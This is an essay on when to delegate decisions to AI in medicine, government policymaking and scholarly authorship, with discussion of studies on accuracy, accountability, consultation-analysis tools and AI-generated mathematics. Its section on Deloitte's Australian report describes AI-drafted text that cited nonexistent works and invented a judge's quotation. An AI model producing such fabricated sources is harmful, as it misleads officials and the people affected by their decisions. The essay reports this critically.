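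This leaves out the value of being able to ask questions when nothing has gone wrong. It also assumes that we can count errors. We can count wrong diagnoses of appendicitis, but nobody can say how often a doctor is wrong about whether a man should risk incontinence for a better chance of a longer life. So a sensible patient might choose the system for the diagnosis, even if it were only moderately more accurate, and the doctor for the treatment decision, even if the system agreed with guidelines more often.

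In practice, a patient can often have both an accurate diagnosis from software and a doctor who answers for it. But teams of doctors and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone, so letting the doctor overrule the software may make the diagnosis less accurate. A clinic could therefore treat the software's diagnosis like a laboratory result. If it didn't fit the patient, the doctor could ask for a repeat or a different test, but she wouldn't replace it with a hunch.

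### What patients say they want

Patients seem to care a good deal about having a particular person to hold responsible. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 men with localised prostate cancer at a Belgian hospital. The survey described a tool that would combine blood tests, medical history and a scan to judge whether a man needed a biopsy. Most of the men agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, but about 45% were willing to use the tool in their own care, 45% were unsure and 10% were unwilling. Among those who were unsure or unwilling, about half were very worried about responsibility for errors, and about half were very worried about losing human contact.

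In interviews, 16 patients consistently assigned responsibility to physicians. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The interviews also suggested that people find an error by AI less acceptable than the same error by a doctor. Doctors had concerns too, and one radiologist complained that the software never indicates when it doesn't have an answer.

A man who minded a machine's mistake about 1.8 times as much as a doctor's would have no reason to prefer MIRA to the board-certified physicians. Even if the missed cancer is the same either way, some of his extra dislike may come from a reasonable concern that nobody will explain or correct the machine's mistake. A hospital could address that concern by naming a doctor who will do both.

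We can't infer from the study what most patients would choose, because it was small, the men came from one hospital, and more than two-thirds had never used AI in diagnosis. The men also weren't asked how much accuracy they would give up for a doctor they could hold responsible. Worries about the doctor-patient relationship seem widespread, though. A paper from the American College of Physicians, which epocrates summarises, cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans feared that AI would worsen their relationship with their clinicians.

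A patient may also want a doctor to be responsible for a decision without wanting to help make it. Some of the Belgian patients asked for more information so that they could take part, while others preferred to leave complicated matters to the physician. For the second group, the doctor's judgement about what they would want matters even more.

### Does a diagnosis need an explanation?

Suppose software marks a faint area on the man's scan as probable cancer. The radiologist sees nothing there, but she knows the software has a better record than she does. She has to decide whether to believe it.

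Some philosophers think a doctor should treat medical AI as an epistemic authority, a source whose superior knowledge gives others good reason to believe what it reports. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) disagree in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*. They build on the philosopher Dylan Popowicz's view that doctors have authority because they have mastered a good method of inquiry, not because they hold more true beliefs. A doctor can help a patient understand what the evidence is and why it is a reason for a biopsy. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that machine learning finds correlations, whereas medicine also aims to explain why things happen, so AI should remain a tool for doctors.

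The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy can be enough to justify using a system, even if nobody can explain how it works. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood because it works, although nobody fully understands how, and he saw no reason to hold software to a higher standard. He also argued that choosing a less accurate system because we can explain it would harm people whose diseases the more accurate one would have caught.

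Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine doesn't settle for this ignorance, and runs randomised trials to establish causes. But a trial can show that lithium causes improvement without showing how. The MASAI trial tested AI-supported screening in much the same way. So their reply is a reason to demand trials of opaque systems, but not to reject a system that has passed one.

London's argument works less well for choosing treatments, because an accurate prediction can be a poor guide to what to do. In the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, which was true because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used that prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that was keeping the asthma patients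 alive. Somebody noticed the problem because the model was simple enough to read.

Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist, worried instead that a system that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive treats length of life as what matters most. For the man with prostate cancer, it might put surgery first even if he would gladly accept a slightly higher risk of dying sooner to avoid incontinence. She feared a new kind of paternalism, in which the computer's ranking overrides the patient's own values, and proposed that designers let those values change the ranking.

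Surgeons can also be biased towards surgery, and software that asked the man what he valued might be less paternalistic than some of them. But he may not know how much he would mind incontinence until he has talked to someone about it. If the software asks him to rate it out of ten before then, its ranking of treatments will be based on a guess.

### From an accurate model to a better decision

London also assumes that a more accurate system leads to better outcomes. Buijsman (2026) challenges this assumption in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on whether that person follows the system when it is right and ignores it when it is wrong.

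People often misjudge when to follow an AI system's advice, as they do in human review generally. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right, while a control group without the system got 55.5%. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another experiment, people who were told a system was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people who were told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time.

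These were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks, but the Kenyan clinicians also left much of their tool's good advice unused. In MASAI, however, radiologists working with the software found more cancers. An accurate tool can therefore lead to better results, but we have to test it together with the people using it to find out whether it does.

Explanations might not solve the problem. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research on "false confirmation", in which a doctor makes a mistake, the AI makes the same one, and she takes its agreement as proof that she was right. They report that software which discloses its reasoning doesn't meaningfully reduce this. Buijsman accepts that current explanations of AI systems mostly fall short. He also has to answer the objection that if accurate systems do badly because people misuse them, a clinic could take people out of the process.

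He therefore combines his argument with others about what patients are owed, including a chance to understand a decision and argue against it. He concludes that we should avoid uses in which AI largely makes the decision and a human only checks it. An opaque system may still help as long as the doctor can explain the final decision without referring to the system. For example, the software's mark on the scan could prompt a biopsy, and the pathologist could then find cancer cells. The doctor can tell the man that he has cancer because of those cells, without having to explain why the software marked that spot.

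This is a sensible way to use opaque software when an independent test exists. When there isn't one, Buijsman's rule can disadvantage patients. A system might predict from subtle patterns that a cancer will return, even though a doctor could point to no visible sign. The man could reasonably want to know about an accurate prediction even if nobody could explain it, and his doctor could honestly tell him how often such predictions come true.

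### Software that adjusts the dose

Some medical software already makes treatment decisions within limits. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc, a system that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, according to Hindustan Times. A clinician sets the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. Kerasidou and Kerasidou note that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has also approved a skin-cancer detection system that can be used autonomously.

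The American College of Physicians thinks autonomous AI should be rare, limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and always able to bring in a clinician. Adjusting insulin isn't obviously low-risk, because too much can make a person lose consciousness, but it is unusually suitable for delegation in other ways. The patient can measure her blood sugar every day, which quickly shows whether a dose was too high or too low. The doctor can also set the target blood sugar and the maximum dose in advance. These limits make the arrangement more acceptable than the word "autonomous" suggests.

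*Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automating a task from replacing a physician, and lists liability at higher levels of autonomy among the unresolved problems. Suppose a woman's doctor sets a target for her blood sugar and a maximum insulin dose. The software raises her dose by four units, still below the maximum. That evening she has a stomach bug, eats nothing and collapses.

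The doctor can answer for the target and the maximum. If she set them too aggressively for a frail patient who lives alone, that was her mistake. The company should answer for how the software chooses a dose within those limits, and for whether it asks about illness and missed meals before raising the dose. If it asked and the patient said she felt fine, perhaps nobody is to blame. The patient still needs someone to explain what happened and lower the dose before the next evening, and the clinic should have told her beforehand who would do this.

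This gives her more than a protocol written for every patient would, if the doctor chose the limits with her in mind. A busy doctor might instead accept the company's preset maximum. The company would then have decided how much risk the woman should take, and her doctor might be unable to tell her why.

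## Policy drafting and public decisions

The woman taking insulin can ask her doctor to lower the limits, but a public rule binds thousands of people who never chose its author and can't opt out. Suppose a transport minister is considering banning large e-bike batteries from commuter trains after several fires. An AI system could probably draft a competent ban in an afternoon, but drafting is only one of five steps in making the rule.

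Someone has to define the problem, which might be fires on trains or cheap batteries that are dangerous wherever people charge them. Officials then gather evidence, including fire records and public comments. They weigh the interests involved, since a ban would protect passengers but stop some delivery riders from getting to work. Then they write the text, which the minister has to defend in parliament, in court and to the riders.

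The evidence is easiest to score. We can check whether a cited study exists, whether the fire statistics add up, and whether a rider's comment was filed under the right heading. We can also score part of the rule's text by checking for undefined terms, conflicts with existing law, or a limit that accidentally bans electric wheelchairs. But nobody can score the definition of the problem or the weighing of interests without first deciding how much a rider's job counts against a small risk of fire. A panel could rate a speech defending the ban, but defending a rule also means answering follow-up questions and changing the rule if the answers are poor.

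The steps also overlap. If the software defines a "large" battery as anything above 250 watt-hours, this apparent detail of wording largely settles how many riders the ban affects. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an AI agent that only compiles evidence makes many small discretionary choices about what to include and how to present it. A minister who delegates the drafting may therefore delegate some of the weighing without noticing.

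### What a good text can't supply

If a law student posted the text of a minister's ban on her own blog, nobody would have to obey it. The minister's ban is binding because an elected parliament gave her office the power to make such rules and can take that power away. Better drafting can't supply this authority. Using AI to draft the text doesn't have to undermine it, since ministers already sign texts that other people wrote.

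Citizens are also entitled to expect the official reasons to be the real ones. In 2019 the US Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The commerce secretary said the answers would help to enforce voting-rights law, but the evidence showed that he had decided to add the question before looking for another department to supply a reason. The Court accepted that he could lawfully have added the question but rejected his decision because the stated reason was contrived. Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes a similar complaint about court judgments whose excellent reasons played no part in the decision. Contriving a rationale is now much easier because an AI system can write a persuasive one for either choice in seconds. Courts rarely examine an official's motives, so they will probably not overturn most decisions that rest on contrived rationales.

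The minister can still make the reasons her own when software drafts them. In a 1936 case about Kansas City stockyard rates, the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed the Secretary of Agriculture's assistants to sift and summarise the evidence. By that standard, software could sort the comments on the battery ban and draft the case for it, as long as the minister considered the comments and the draft before deciding, and would have changed her mind if the case had been weak.

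Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that officials owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the people a decision affects. A minister who makes a decision about train services, for example, owes an account of how she reached it even to citizens who never take the train. For power to be legitimate, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell that officials are using it by a proper procedure and with proper authority. Officials who rely on software they can't explain make this impossible.

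This standard could be too demanding, because few voters could follow the ministry's existing cost models either. It seems more reasonable if it only requires that some outsiders, such as journalists, auditors, opposition politicians or academics, can check. Software that nobody outside the ministry can examine would fail even this version.

Danaher described a broader danger in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By algocracy he means government in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit how far people can take part in them or understand them. His argument is roughly:

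1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Relying heavily on algorithms limits both.
3. So relying heavily on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Danaher models this on the philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Some people may know better than others what the government should do, but this doesn't give them the right to rule, because others can reasonably refuse to accept them as rulers. Danaher thinks the threat grows as algorithms improve, because slowing them down so that people can take part becomes harder to justify. He considers several remedies, including human review, and doubts that any of them fully works.

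Someone who cares only about results will reject the first premise. Whether the second holds depends on which step the government delegates. Citizens would have little to do if an algorithm weighed the interests and chose the rule, but they might have more influence if it helped officials take in 50,000 comments that would otherwise have been skimmed.

### The case for delegating

Speed matters because people are harmed while a rule is being written. If the battery ban would prevent one serious fire a year, taking three years to write it allows three fires. Software might also keep definitions consistent across hundreds of regulations that different teams wrote decades apart.

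It could also miss fewer comments. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a British tool that processes every response, and notes that people analysing a large consultation by hand sometimes read only a sample. Suppose 10 of 5,000 people point out that the battery limit would ban electric wheelchairs. Officials who read 200 responses at random have about a 33% chance of seeing at least one of those comments. If only one person makes the point, the chance is 4%.

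*Regulating by Robot* (2017), by the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, argues that existing American administrative law could accommodate agencies that use machine learning to decide cases and even to make rules. Congress can give an agency power if it sets a principle to guide the agency, and an algorithm needs a still more precise goal, which officials would have to set. Courts decide what procedure a person is due by weighing the person's interests, the risk of error and the government's costs, and an accurate algorithm does well on that test. An agency can give reasons by explaining what goal it set, which data it used and how it tested the results. Courts often defer to agencies on technical questions like these.

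This argument is convincing for a system that picks which trains to inspect, because officials can state the goal and measure the results. It is less convincing for a language model that drafts rules. An official who asks for "a rule on e-bike batteries" hasn't set a precise goal, so the model will fill in the rest, including the explanation the agency gives to the court.

### Rules drafted with Gemini

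In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. Attendees at a December demonstration recalled the presenter telling staff that the software could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues "We want good enough," according to notes of a meeting. He also said that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

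Under this plan, Gemini would draft rules, the department's staff would check them, and the White House's regulatory office would review the result. The department would still answer for the rules in court. The department didn't respond to ProPublica's questions, so the procedure may be more careful than the presentation suggested. One staff member said AI had already drafted an unpublished aviation rule.

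Zerzan's aim has some merit, because a good-enough rule this year can be better than an excellent one in three years. But staff would have to catch mistakes in the preamble, where an American agency explains why it chose a rule and replies to significant comments. Courts rely on the preamble when they decide whether the agency reasoned properly, yet one attendee recalled the presenter calling most of the text in preambles "word salad".

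In the early 1980s, the US Department of Transportation's road-safety agency scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts, arguing that manufacturers would fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the agency had acted arbitrarily, in part because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. A staff member who proofreads a fluent AI-drafted preamble will find the typing errors and may find an invented citation, but she will notice a missing option only if she knows the subject well enough to think of it herself. ProPublica found that the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, after President Trump returned to office.

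### Sorting the public's answers

The British government has delegated a narrower task and published much more about how well it went. Its Incubator for AI developed Consult, a tool that analyses written responses to public consultations. Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and the tool then assigns each response to one or more themes.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injections. Six officials split the responses between them, looked at the themes Consult had assigned, and corrected any they disagreed with. They made no changes to 60% of responses. The evaluation also gives an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that are right) with recall (the share of the right themes that the tool finds):

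F1 = 2 ÷ (1/precision + 1/recall)

If an official assigns themes A, B and C to a response and Consult assigns only A and B, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. Consult's average F1 in Scotland was 0.76.

Consult did worst with people who said something unexpected. Officials used the label "Other", meaning a reason that wasn't on the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given", so some people it recorded as giving no reason had probably given one that wasn't on the list. Officials later said that most of these missing themes had appeared in a longer list that Consult generated earlier, so a better list might solve much of the problem.

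A second evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covered a consultation on disability benefits, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses. Reviewers used the equivalent label for only 4.5% of responses. Consult did about equally well on responses from disabled and non-disabled people. Consult's F1 score against a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

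Every reviewer started from Consult's answer, which weakens the comparison. People who lightly edit the same text usually each end up closer to the original than to each other's version. We would therefore expect reviewers to agree more with Consult than with each other even if Consult were fairly mediocre, especially as the median review took 19 seconds. When two reviewers looked at responses from an organised campaign, Consult's scores against them were 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers. In a later round with one reviewer, the score was 0.86. Clearer themes and a reviewer who made fewer changes could each explain part of that increase.

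The Department for Transport's results also suggest that seeing the software's answer influences people's judgment. Its tool scored 0.75 against people who had sorted responses without seeing the tool's answers, and 0.93 against people who had edited those answers. The two tests used different consultations, so we can't attribute the whole gap to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. But 0.75 is still a respectable score for a task on which people often disagree.

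According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable because Consult had two chances to match. A third group of people who agreed with each of the others 55% of the time would match at least one of them up to about 80% of the time if those agreements were unrelated. Agreements would overlap on easy responses, which would lower that figure, so Consult may have done better than a third group. The F1 scores in the same announcement are a fairer comparison and are also higher for Consult, at 0.79 and 0.82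 against the two groups, compared with 0.74 between the groups.

Twenty-two hours is about a second and a half per response, so the experts can't have read them all, though the team did read the responses from stakeholders in detail. The Department for Transport defends a similar division of labour. Its officials must read a random sample of responses and check the list of themes, but they can choose whether to check how the software assigned those themes. This seems sensible, because a theme missing from the list affects everyone who raised it, while one badly sorted comment barely changes the totals. The approach is less reassuring for the single comment about wheelchairs. The transport tool searches separately for rare points that matter to policy, and officials kept most of the ones it found, but they could easily have missed whatever the software missed.

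Sources also disagree about what the totals are for. Makinson and colleagues call the ranking of themes the key driver of policy recommendations. The Department for Transport warns that people choose whether to respond, so a common theme isn't necessarily a popular or important one. The department has the stronger argument, because a consultation isn't a vote. One person who notices that the ban covers wheelchairs should influence the minister more than a thousand people who copied the same paragraph from a website.

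Officials and software share the drafting and checking in these cases, and ministers remain answerable for the policy. A citizen may still struggle to find out what happened to her comment. When a member of parliament asked about publishing the evidence and submissions behind the water review, the minister replied that this was for the independent commission to decide (Hardy, 2025, *Independent Water Commission*). By then the government had decided to abolish the water regulator.

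### The Deloitte report

Australia's case went wrong more publicly. The employment department, DEWR, paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000 to review the computer system behind its rules for penalising people on unemployment benefits. The review was meant to check whether the software's rules could be traced to the law. This mattered because the national ombudsman had found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled people's payments under the same framework, according to Austaxpolicy.

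Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, write that readers found the published version cited academic works that don't exist and quoted words a judge had never written. Deloitte admitted using AI, corrected the report and repaid part of the fee. The correction removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections.

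Deloitte's staff used AI to help draft the report, and both Deloitte and the department had a chance to check it. Emails that DEWR later released show that at midday on 1 July 2025, an official proposed that the department send any comments on the final report by the end of the next day. Officials may have read earlier drafts, but neither organisation caught the errors. An academic who studies welfare law caught them after publication. He questioned several works, including a book about the benefits agency credited to a real law professor who hadn't written it. This was roughly the outside check that Lazar's standard calls for, and it worked because anyone can look up a book. An outsider would have found it much harder to spot a mistake in the analysis of the computer system.

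Deloitte did answer to its client, the department. In an October letter to the department's head, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that its review processes had failed. The department said in a public statement, quoted by Region, that Deloitte had carried out the review and confirmed the incorrect references. The refund also went to the department. But the people with the most at stake were those whose payments the system could stop, and Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) accepted no duty of care to anyone except the government. A person who had lost her benefits could ask the department for an explanation, and the department could cite a report that she had no standing to challenge with Deloitte.

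According to the revised statement of assurance, the corrections don't affect the findings at all. This may well be true, because the main evidence came from examining the software and its rules. But if so, the missing works weren't among Deloitte's reasons, and readers had been misled about what supported its conclusions. If the findings did depend on those works, removing the citations should have changed something. Either way, a reader has good reason to ask how much of the remaining argument is real.

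### Testing before buying

A government trying to discover such problems in advance could look at an AI agent's scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks that companies usually cite in their advertising. Rystrøm and colleagues asked whether any of these benchmarks would give a public body the information it needs. They derived criteria for a useful benchmark from theories of public administration. Such a benchmark should test linked tasks that make up a whole process, use realistic work, cover tasks specific to the public sector, and report both cost and fairness between groups.

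They applied these criteria to more than 1,300 papers, and no benchmark met them all. Only 1.9% of the papers reported any measure of fairness, and 20.7% reported cost. Only eight benchmarks tested a process specific to the public sector, in areas such as court administration and logistics. An AI model did most of the classifying, and its classifications agreed poorly with the researchers' on whether a benchmark tested a whole process. But the model counted more benchmarks as meeting that criterion than the researchers did, so it probably didn't miss one that met them all.

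Governments' own trials can come closer to real policy work than published benchmarks do. The Consult evaluation for disability benefits used real responses, real officials and a test of fairness. But it covered only one task, and linked tasks can fail in ways that single ones don't. If the software leaves wheelchairs off the list of themes, the official who weighs the interests won't think of them, and the system that drafts the ban will include wheelchairs in it. Every later step could still score perfectly, because each worked correctly from what it received.

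No benchmark of this kind could show that the reasons in a minister's preamble were her own. Someone would have to question her to test that.

### Does it seem fair?

Some critics argue that people won't accept decisions by machines, however good the results are. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested this by asking members of the public to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before either a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when it gave a decision people could interpret. In some circumstances, participants rated the AI proceedings as no less fair than human ones.

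Surprisingly, the gap seemed to come more from their doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine couldn't listen or understand. If that is right, some of the resistance should fade as people see AI systems get more answers right. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, suggests that the case for robot judges would become much stronger if someone could show they were more accurate, though he notes that legal scholars disagree sharply about whether taking part has value apart from the outcome.

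Later research suggests that people's views of AI in public decisions depend on which step it performs. In a survey published in 2024, Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel found that people thought it fairer for judges to use algorithms to gather information than to use them at later stages, such as choosing the decision. Similarly, when the Department for Transport asked the public about using AI in consultations, participants were generally comfortable with it analysing the responses, partly because people would still write the government's reply. But in a 2024 survey that the department cites, only 30% of adults said they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks.

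These studies measure perceived fairness, which a government can raise without treating anyone better. For example, it could have a chatbot talk politely with each rider about the battery ban and then ignore everything the riders said. Their fairness ratings would probably rise, at least until they learned that they had been ignored.

The automated umpires that Hasday describes in minor-league baseball show what a fairer arrangement might include. Human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong, and even critics admit that the machines are more accurate. In one version, a person makes the calls and each team can challenge a limited number, which the machine then reviews. Challenges work well for applying a rule, but they can't settle which rule to apply. The league had to decide which strike zone the machine should enforce, because human umpires had never quite followed the written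 one and players had come to expect the umpires' version.

A delivery rider might likewise have two complaints. The first is that his battery is under the limit. Software with access to the battery's specifications could perhaps settle that quickly, and if the software got his case wrong, the EU's right to human intervention in automated decisions could help him. The second is that the limit is too low, and he would lose his job for very little gain in safety. Reading the rule correctly doesn't resolve this complaint. He needs someone who has the authority to change the limit, knows why it is there, and can be persuaded that it's wrong.

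## Scholarship and authorship

Unlike a minister, who can bind people whether or not they agree, a scholar has to convince them, usually by publishing a paper. How much of that paper an AI system could produce depends on what readers want from it.

Suppose a mathematician proves that engineers can always lay out a certain kind of network flat, with no wires crossing. A chip designer only needs to know that this is true. Another mathematician wants to know why, because the reason might help with networks that need a few crossings. A journal editor who doubts a step in the proof wants someone who will defend it or admit that it fails.

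If a paper matters only because its result is true, a scholar can delegate everything, including the writing, as long as something reliable checks the result. If the point is understanding, software can still search the literature and even find the proof, but somebody has to work through it until she can explain it to a colleague. If the paper is a claim that a named person will defend, she can delegate any work she could still defend afterwards. That may take less insight than explaining the proof to a colleague, just as a doctor can defend relying on a troponin test without knowing its chemistry.

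Most papers serve all three purposes, in proportions that differ between fields.

### Why journals refuse AI authors

The rules on authorship mostly protect the third purpose. In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says that authorship confers credit and implies responsibility and accountability. It requires an author to have contributed substantially to the research, helped write or critically revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

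The last condition requires an author to make sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about the paper's accuracy or integrity. She doesn't have to know every part of the paper.

An AI system could arguably meet the first two conditions by analysing data and drafting the text. It can also state that it approves the final version if asked. But approving a paper means deciding to stand behind it, and nothing commits the system to act if a reader later finds a mistake. Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, a publisher's adaptation of the committee's text, justifies the ban on the grounds that AI tools can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Authors may use these tools but must disclose how, and they remain responsible for the result.

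The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in every field, adds that AI tools can't manage copyright or declare whether they have conflicts of interest, because they aren't legal entities. The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts the same position. A declaration of conflicts is useful only because a journal can penalise whoever makes a false one. The point about conflicts seems the weakest, since a developer could easily declare on an AI system's behalf that it sells the system, but the journal would then have to penalise the developer if the declaration were false.

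The medical journal editors haven't softened their position as AI systems have improved. ICMJE (2026) added a section in January on the use of AI by authors, reviewers and editors.

### Contribution or answerability?

Being willing to answer for a paper isn't enough to make someone its author. A head of department who adds her name to a trainee's paper is willing to answer for it, but the medical editors' conditions exclude her because she did none of the work.

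A researcher who designs a study, writes most of the paper and dies a week before submission can't approve the final version or answer for the work. Journals commonly list her as an author anyway, with a note recording her death. This practice is hard to explain if authorship depends only on accountability, because a dead author can't be held accountable any more than an AI system can. One explanation is that her co-authors answer for the paper while she receives the credit she earned. People have a claim to credit for their work, and we have little reason so far to think that AI systems do.

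The rule therefore requires authors to have contributed to the work and to be answerable for it, with an exception for authors who have died. It excludes AI regardless of how much the AI contributed.

When AI does 99% of the work, the rule can leave a paper with no author. A person who types a famous problem into a chatbot and receives a complete proof has hardly made a substantial contribution, so she cannot be an author either. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026, when it published ten results that its systems had produced. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it came about, but that the staff who prepared the manuscripts "take responsibility for their correctness".

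Dividing authorship into doing the work and vouching for it is an old idea. In 1997, Drummond Rennie, an editor at the medical journal JAMA, and two colleagues proposed replacing authors with a list of who did what, plus "guarantors" who vouch for the whole paper. They worried about papers with dozens of authors, none of whom would answer for a fraud. Their scheme suits AI-written work quite well, provided the guarantor has actually checked the work.

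### Two rejected papers

Work is hardest to check when nobody has written down what a good answer would look like. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers, which the agents couldn't look up, to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables has drifted from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

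The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They started with ideas close to those of the original authors, but the authors gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' main weakness was judging when they had answered the question. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which its grader called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. They gave up on the ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, but they weren't cheating, and they dropped attractive claims that their own experiments didn't support.

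The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. For now, a researcher could probably delegate the experiments to such an agent, but not the decision about whether they are sufficient.

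### 722 manuscripts

About two months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published what looks like the opposite finding, in the form of 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that posed the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the day marked the start of "a new era".

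Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's model differs from those that Kirgis and colleagues tested, and so does the work. Much of mathematics has a clear standard in Moor's sense, because a proof either works or doesn't. A model can therefore attempt 4,000 problems, fail at most, and still produce a few hundred proofs whose soundness isn't affected by the failures. That reasoning doesn't hold for the experimental papers. If a company submitted 4,000 of those to conferences and reported the acceptances, some would be bad papers that a careless reviewer had let through.

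The failures still matter for judging the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems it couldn't solve. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he also told Scientific American that people should treat claims that a single agent solved problems on the first attempt as unverified until others can use the model. OpenAI hasn't released its prompts or the computing time for each problem.

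### What a machine-checked proof settles

Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. About 42% of the main results have such a version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the system's axioms and any further assumptions declared in the proof. In practice, a proof that passes Lean's check can be trusted, because the part of the program that does the checking is small and many people have examined it. Such checks are also becoming quick. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, and only 17 hours on formalising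 and verifying it.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts that lacked a full Lean version, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the error. A computer checking a full Lean version would have rejected the faulty step.

A proof checker such as Lean can't tell whether a formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every whole number above 5 and below 3 is prime, because there are no such numbers to serve as counterexamples. This error is obvious, but a definition buried in a long file can contain the same kind, and only a person or system that knows the intended theorem will notice it.

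A valid proof may also establish something mathematicians already know or have no reason to care about, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven were relevant and only one was formally verified.

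A proof can be correct without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. According to Infobae, one mathematician couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Another considered some of the texts slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A third thought the ones he had seen cited other people's work better than usual.

A specialist who needed a week for each manuscript would take about 15 years to read all 722. Formal proof can shorten the search for errors, but it helps much less with working out what a result means. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, recommends that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice," with experts in each subject guiding the work.

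### Who gives the seminar?

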